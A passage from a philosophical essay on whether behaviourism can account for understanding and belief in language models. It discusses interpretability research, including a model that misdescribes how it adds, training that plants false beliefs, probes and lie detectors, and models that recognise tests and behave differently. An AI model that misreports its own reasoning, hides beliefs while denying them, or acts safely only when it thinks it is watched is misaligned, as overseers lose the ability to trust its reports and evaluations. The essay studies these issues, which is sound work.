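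All these figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved considerably since. But the gap between stating something and using it remains, at least in small models. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested whether three open models could use what they identified about a character's state of mind to predict her actions. For each short story, the models chose between two answers about what the character knew or thought, and between two about what she would do. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, got 99.4 per cent of the questions about her state of mind right but only 28.9 per cent of those about her actions, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the researchers restated the character's state of mind, the model predicted 63.2 per cent of her actions correctly. Saxena and colleagues add that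 this kind of improvement does not prove the model had all the necessary knowledge from the start.

### Why the failures do not refute behaviourism

Ontological behaviourists can accept all of this, because failing to apply a definition is itself behaviour. On their view, understanding haikus consists in being disposed to define, recognise, write and correct them, and a model that can only define them has only the first of these dispositions. The study shows that a definition is too small a sample of a model's behaviour to show that it understands, just as one bull's-eye did not show that Ryle's soldier could shoot.

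Even a behaviourist could accept the definition of potemkin understanding, because it implies that anyone who would classify every relevant text correctly understands the concept. Two systems that would classify every text alike have the same interpretation, so they understand the concept equally well, whatever is inside them. By this standard, a machine like Block's that looked up its answers in a list could understand haikus perfectly.

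Mancoridis and colleagues observed that models gave conflicting answers, and concluded that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. Conflicting representations would explain the answers, but so would a single representation that the model used unreliably, and asking more questions might not show which explanation is right.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers can now look inside a language model to some extent. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The study found that the model planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and it also examined how the model adds.

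A single artificial neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, with 30 million "features". Many of these respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. To study arithmetic, the researchers recorded the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to a particular answer.

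Researchers found that a language model used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produced a sum near 92. The other combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and produced a sum ending in 5. Together the routes give the right answer, 95, because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it claimed to have used the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding it to 3 and 5. They also traced how it produced the answer in that conversation and found that it had used the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted its parameters to make its answers more accurate.

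Tracing gives only a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement imitates it imperfectly, so the researchers tested their hypotheses by changing the activity of features in the original. For example, the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, apparently because 36 and 1959 make 1995. When they replaced this feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what they thought.

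The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose to describe successful cases, and even there they think they found only a small fraction of what was going on. Other researchers describe addition differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a model that computes, in parallel, the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers. A summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, reports that researchers at MIT found models that represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotating it. These accounts may partly agree, since the remainder after division by 10 is the last digit.

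Carrying the 1 is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, and one could defend the model's explanation on that ground. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that when we ask someone why she said something, we usually want reasons that support it, not a description of the mechanism. But the researchers had asked how the model *got* the answer, and its explanation of that was wrong.

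### Would a different method mean less understanding?

Suppose a second system adds by carrying, and both systems would give the same answers to every question about addition, including questions about how they add. A behaviourist has to say that the two systems understand addition equally well.

Two real systems with different methods would probably behave differently in some cases. The rough route gives the right result only when its estimate is within 5 of the true sum, so an estimate 6 too low would make the final answer wrong by 10. Carrying also works for numbers of any length, but the two routes might not. A behaviourist can count all of these as differences in understanding. She denies only that the method matters when it makes no difference to anything the system would do.

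For these two methods, her answer seems right. Many people add 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, and a child who sees why this works may understand addition better than one who carries by rote. A printed table of the 10,000 sums is a harder case because, unlike Block's list of conversations, which would not fit in the universe, it would fit in a booklet. The behaviourist can reply that understanding addition also involves adding longer numbers, noticing a mistake in a bill and seeing that the order of the numbers does not matter, none of which the table can do. But if someone extended the table to cover all of these, she would have to say that it understood addition.

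A functionalist's answer depends on how much detail she includes in the causal role. She might require only that states standing for the two numbers produce a state standing for their sum, which the system can then use for other purposes. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to meet this condition. It used the same feature for sums, journal dates and astronomical tables, and it could use 4 + 5 as a step towards (4 + 5) × 3 without giving 9 as its answer. A lookup table with a separate entry for each sum has no such common state. Requiring carrying as well would exclude both the model and a child who adds by counting on her fingers.

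A representationalist asks whether the model represents the numbers and their sum. The features labelled "near 92" and "ends in 5" look like parts of a representation of 95. But the researchers chose those labels, and someone would still have to show that the features represent numbers and not just patterns of digits in text. A representationalist may also think that understanding requires the same representation to guide both the adding and the explaining. On that view, the model lacks understanding even when its sum and its explanation are both correct.

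Some of this would show up in behaviour. If a teacher convinced a child who adds by carrying to stop carrying the 1, the child would start to answer 85. A model whose explanations are disconnected from its adding might accept the new rule and still answer 95.

A behaviourist will find it harder to deny another mental difference between the two systems. If both have beliefs, the one that carries may know how it gets its answers, while the other is mistaken, although both give the same account of their method. The behaviourist can treat this as Kim treated his replica, which seems to remember an attack it never experienced. Both systems believe that they carry, and what happens inside them determines only whether that belief is true.

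### Signs learned from human text

The model learned from explanations of carrying by people who understand addition, so its own explanation sounds like theirs. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, develop a similar point about consciousness, using the idea of mimicry from biology. A hoverfly has stripes like a wasp's but no sting, so a bird that infers a sting from the stripes will be right about wasps but wrong about hoverflies. *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024) defines a mimic as something with a superficial feature that evolution or a designer has made to resemble a superficial feature of something else, in order to affect an audience.

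Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should assume that aliens with sophisticated behaviour are conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious when others like them were not. But they do not extend this assumption to systems designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness, including many current AI systems. By this reasoning, we should assume that the Newcomers are conscious, but not assume the same of a language model that talks exactly as they do. In slides from the same year, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) add that their argument does not apply to AI that does not rely on mimicry.

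The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call a related difficulty the *gaming problem*. In a 2023 piece in YFile, the news site of York University in Toronto, they describe how a system without feelings could use human text to reproduce the behaviour that persuades people it has them, even without intending to deceive anyone. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch contrasts language models with mice, because nobody has to worry that a mouse behaving as if it were in pain has learned what people find persuasive.

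These arguments about feelings also apply to understanding. Suppose we think it 50 per cent likely that someone understands haikus, and that 95 per cent of people who understand them can define one. If only 5 per cent of people who do not understand haikus can define one, a correct definition raises the probability to 95 per cent. But suppose we are testing a system trained on human text, and 90 per cent of such systems that do not understand haikus can still define one. If the other figures stay the same, a correct definition raises the probability only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent.

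Some signs of understanding are harder to copy than others. Definitions of the haiku are easy to find, but a poem from a recent competition is not in a model's training text, which is why Mancoridis and colleagues used such poems. Shieber's point about lists also applies to long sums. There are nearly 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, too many for a system to have copied the answers. Feelings are different, because a system could cry out convincingly in a new situation without feeling pain.

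The mimicry and gaming arguments weaken behaviour as evidence of understanding, but they do not show that understanding consists in something other than behaviour. A behaviourist can accept that a model's fluent definitions are poor evidence that it will use the concepts correctly, because the difference between a mimic and what it copies can itself be behavioural, as it is between the hoverfly and the wasp. Ontological behaviourism is false if a system could have every disposition of a person who understands addition and still not understand it, but the fact that a system learned by imitation does not show that this is possible. Two systems might have exactly the same dispositions although only one acquired them from human text. We would have less reason to trust the behaviour we had seen from that one, but it would not follow that it understood less.

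Birch would prefer to look for computational signs of sentience beneath a model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues' tracing of a model's computations provides roughly this kind of evidence about understanding, and a behaviourist can also use it to predict behaviour. If researchers discover that a system answers two-digit sums from a table, they can predict, before testing it, that it will fail on three-digit sums.

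## Facts planted in a language model by training

A cook who believes that cakes bake at 450°F will give that figure when asked, but he will also set his oven to 450, plan his work around a very hot kitchen, and object to a recipe that gives 350. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted this false fact and 23 others in language models and tested whether the models then acted on them in similarly varied ways. They also examined the models' internal activity to see whether the planted facts resembled what the models had learned in ordinary training.

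### Three ways to plant a fact

For each fact, the researchers prepared several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. They then tried three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B accept the fact.

- Prompting puts the false information in the instructions that precede a conversation and leaves the model's parameters alone. The researchers had another model write 20 persuasive versions and kept the best one.
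- Editing changes the parameters directly. A method called AlphaEdit tries to replace one stored association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes.
- Synthetic document finetuning continues the model's training on invented textbook passages, news articles and academic papers that fit the false fact. The researchers used 40,000 of these for each fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

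### Using the fact and defending it

Some tests gave the models tasks in which the planted fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Both the prompted models and the models trained on documents usually relied on the planted fact. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The edited models did badly, often picking up one piece of the story without the rest.

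The researchers also tested whether models would give up the planted fact when challenged. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the mistake in a text that contained the planted fact, and they had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the fact, but the models trained on documents mostly kept to it, and some cited invented evidence in reply. Having a reasoning model think for longer before it answered also made little difference. It changed sides partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases.

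Planted facts that contradict basic knowledge were the exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its behaviour was inconsistent, much like that of Ryle's skater, who insisted that the ice would hold but kept to the edge.

So far the experiment suits a behaviourist well, because "depth" of belief has meant only how much of the believer's pattern of dispositions a model has. She can also use dispositions to explain the difference between believing and pretending. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a planted fact was true, it did well on direct questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The models trained on documents did not show this drop, except on the least plausible facts.

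But the researchers also gave a reason for looking inside the model, which is that it might be trained to act as if a statement were true "without really believing it". They expected such a model to represent the statement differently from the truths it knows. A behaviourist can agree that a model could act this way without belief if "act" means acting in the tests that somebody has run, but not if it means acting in every possible situation.

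### How a linear probe works

While a language model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small separate program that takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, a probe for truth calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

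and p is its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0. A statement with activations 1.5 and 1 would get a total of 2, and p would be 0.88. A statement with activations 0 and 1 would get a total of −1, and p would be 0.27.

To train the probe, researchers label statements as true or false, record the model's activations for each, and adjust the probe's weights until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. They then test the probe on new statements.

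The labels are necessary because nothing in a list of numbers marks one direction as "the model takes this to be true". Researchers must start with examples where they already have some idea of what the model believes. They can use obvious truths, assuming that a capable model believes, for instance, that Paris is the capital of France. Or they can use the model's behaviour, keeping only the questions it answers correctly when it has no reason to do otherwise. Either way, the probe depends on an earlier judgement about the model's beliefs, made without a probe. The scientists in Putnam's thought experiment about V-waves likewise had to start by matching the waves with the thoughts of people who could report what they were thinking.

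### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge and applied it to the planted facts. For most of these facts, the probe classified the planted statement as true and the correct one as false, both in the prompted models and in the models trained on documents. But the prompted models were the ones that abandoned the planted facts under pressure, so if the probe measured settled belief, it was wrong about them. It may instead have measured something more temporary, such as what a model treats as true in the current conversation. The researchers relied on the behavioural tests and concluded that the prompted models' underlying beliefs had not changed.

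They also ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the model, and also used 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 topics, then tested it on statements about the remaining topic. Because some of the planted facts were true, a probe could not succeed merely by detecting which facts came from invented documents. The table combines these results with the main model's behaviour after training on documents.

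| Kind of fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Detected none |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Missed three of five |
| Technical claim | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Detected |
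| Claim against basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Detected |

The models used and defended the technical claims, yet a probe could tell those claims from truths. Slocum and colleagues warn that this does not necessarily mean the models disbelieved them. They found that one of the stricter probes relied partly on signs of hypothetical scenarios and on how "normal" a statement seemed. Their invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have detected a trace of how the model learned the claim. People also remember some things as surprising without doubting them.

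### Conditions for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state has to meet for a probe to have found belief and not something that merely accompanies it. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: what we read from the state should mostly be true, on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
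- *Coherence*: the readings should fit together. If "Paris is in France" comes out as true, "Paris is not in France" should come out as false, and rewording a sentence should not change the result.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and plants.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

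Accuracy is not enough to show that a probe detects truth, because many other properties go together with truth in any practical set of examples, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested a probe that was over 80 per cent accurate on common facts. When they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. Other researchers have looked for a coherent pattern without using labels, but too many patterns are coherent, including "true in some imaginary world".

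Later studies have found similar weaknesses. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), internal signs of truth become less reliable after superficial changes of wording or format. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, negation and a move to a different collection of exam questions made the probes perform worse, but a change of register did little harm.

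Testing the condition of use requires an intervention. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella, and we then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, we have some evidence that it was using the state we altered. The test is harder to apply in general, because what a system does with a belief depends on what else is going on inside it. For example, a system that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but it gives different answers from an honest one.

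These are conditions for calling an internal *representation* a belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief require no internal representation. If they were conditions for having beliefs at all, supervenient behaviourism would be false, because Block's machine has no state that meets them but could give the same answers as a system that has one. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside language models because researchers can inspect and alter every number in them, and because the behavioural evidence seemed thin to them. Smolin and Wilder have since added to that evidence by estimating a model's degrees of belief from its answers alone.

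### Truth, or the expected answer?

Dylan Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the problem of coinciding properties. In a game, the model Gemma-2-9B reads a secret value, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu rewarded it for doing this until it lied to rivals every time.

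A probe trained only on conversations with allies then ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards, scoring 0.006 where guessing would score 0.5. With an ally, the true value and the value the model is supposed to give are always the same, so this probe could have been tracking either. When Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, it scored 1.000. The information was therefore present in both kinds of conversation, and the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from itself. The game is very simple, and the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may only have read a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu claims to have shown that the value can be recovered, not that the model believes it.

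The problem arises in practice when researchers test lie detectors. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so testing a detector requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found little evidence that most of them believed their statements to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to say it.

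The researchers therefore trained 13 models that mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One model, trained to take its user to be female, used feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. Detectors based on activations or word probabilities had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were merely told to lie, where guessing scores 0.5. On the trained models they scored only 0.50 to 0.65. A detector that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

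Cooney and colleagues point out that the method is circular, because showing that a model has a hidden belief is already a way of detecting its lies. The evidence for that belief was also behavioural in a broad sense, since it consisted of text, including French grammar. The researchers used this evidence to judge the probes.

### Two roles for internal evidence

If ontological behaviourism is true, a probe detects neither a belief nor part of one, and it matters only because it may help us predict what the model would do in situations we have not tested. If the view is false, a probe could also reveal a mental difference between two systems that would behave alike in every situation.

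Suppose a company trains one model from the start on a library in which every cookbook gives 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes. It plants the same figure in a second model, which had originally learned 350°F. Both models pass every behavioural test the company runs, but a probe classifies "cakes bake at 450°F" as true in the first model and false in the second.

The company has run a limited number of tests, so the models' dispositions may still differ. If the second model reverts to recommending 350°F in one conversation in 10,000, it has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests chosen at random. The probe gives the company a reason to test further, perhaps by having the model advise someone whose cakes keep burning. If the model then recommends 350°F, the probe has helped the company find a difference in behaviour. A behaviourist will say that the second model lacked some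 of the dispositions that make up the belief. Her opponent may say that a hidden disbelief caused the lapse, but he can't prove it from the lapse, because the two models were not behavioural duplicates after all.

Suppose that no conversation would ever bring out a difference. Engineers could still test whether the second model uses what the probe detects by altering those activations and seeing whether its answers change. If the answers stay the same, the probe has probably found a trace that the model doesn't use, like the traces of surprise in the invented documents, and hardly anyone would call that disbelief.

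If the answers change, the case against behaviourism looks stronger. Perhaps the second model still retrieves 350°F and then converts it to 450°F, so that it recommends 350°F when the engineers disable the conversion. A representationalist might say that the model believed all along that 350°F was correct. The behaviourist will answer that the model's tendency to recommend 350°F after this intervention no more counts as a behavioural disposition than Byrne's tendency to twitch when someone stimulates his brain. Another probe cannot settle this dispute, because the probe's label "false" came from examples in which representation and behaviour matched, and the two sides disagree about whether the label still applies when they differ. Showing that the probe reveals a mental difference requires an argument about what belief is, of the kind that Block tried to give.

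The details of the example also help the behaviourist. For the models to be duplicates, the second model has to convert 350°F to 450°F before it draws any conclusion that could affect its output, whether about crusts, ovens or maintenance budgets. 450°F then guides everything it does, and 350°F is only a step towards it. Under the condition of use, the representation of 450°F is therefore the better candidate for the belief. Someone could describe a model in which 350°F also guides a separate line of thought that never affects its output. But it is much less obvious that this thought would amount to believing anything than that Ilse's hidden pain hurts.

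### Believing a fact or going along with it

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used internal evidence because they thought behaviour could not settle whether a model believed a fact or merely followed it. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing a statement of the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put new false facts in the tag, for instance that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The original model acted on such facts without mentioning the tag in 9 per cent of its answers to simple questions, and the model trained on 10,000 facts did so in 86 per cent.

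The researchers looked for silent doubt with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into words the model is inclined towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often when the original model had a false fact in its tag, but hardly appeared in the trained model. This is some evidence that the trained model was not privately rejecting the fact, though it may instead have stopped classifying tagged statements as true or false.

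Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. The model mentioned the tag less, but they warn that it may have learned only not to mention where the fact came from. Rewarding a model for passing a test of belief makes the test worse evidence of belief. The same would be true of a probe if developers trained a model to satisfy it.

A behaviourist can explain more of the difference between believing a fact and following it than the researchers suggest. The model trained with tags acts on a fact only when the tag contains it, whereas a model trained on documents about that fact alone needs no tag. The tagged facts also held up less well when users objected. These are differences in what the models would do, and a behaviourist can use them to explain "going along with it".

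### When a model recognises a test

In all these experiments, researchers infer a model's dispositions from its behaviour in tests. If the model can detect that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness), its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured evaluation awareness in six models with public parameters, ranging in size from 7 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models prompts from evaluations and from ordinary use, and trained linear probes on the models' activations to tell the two apart. In every model, the probe at the best layer had a ranking score above 0.7, well above chance. This shows that the activations differ between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models act on the difference, and the probes might partly have detected features of layout or style that are common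 in tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to consider that it might be in one and act on that. It treats how often models mention being tested as a lower bound on how often they recognise a test. Models that do not reason in writing mention being tested less than 1 per cent of the time, but they do not obviously behave as though they were unaware of it.

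Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 10 per cent of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. It will then give harmful advice in only 1 per cent of tests, a tenth of the ordinary rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but will not correct this error. Shieber's assumption of random sampling also fails if the model recognises tests.

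One remedy would be to plant the belief that no test is taking place. Sutradhar and Roger tried something like this in a few scenarios, but their tag did not clearly work better than ordinary instructions, and they did not claim that the model believed the tag's description of the model's situation. A capable model might also recognise the planted information as fiction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a search for such doubts in the written reasoning of about 80,000 samples. The automatic graders raised many false alarms, and the researchers did not check how many real doubts the graders had missed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model holds a planted belief is essentially the same problem as checking whether it holds any other belief.

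Evaluation awareness is a serious problem for anyone who infers beliefs from test results, but it does not count against the behaviourist's account of what belief is. What a model is disposed to do depends on its circumstances, including any signs that it is being tested. An employee who works hard only when the manager is in the room has definite dispositions, even if the manager never finds out what they are. A model that gives safe advice in tests and harmful advice elsewhere has different dispositions from one that gives safe advice everywhere, so a behaviourist can say that the two differ mentally. She can also say that recognising a test consists in responding to its signs in suitable ways. On that view, a model that would never respond differently to test prompts and ordinary ones has not recognised the tests, even if a probe could separate the two kinds of prompt.
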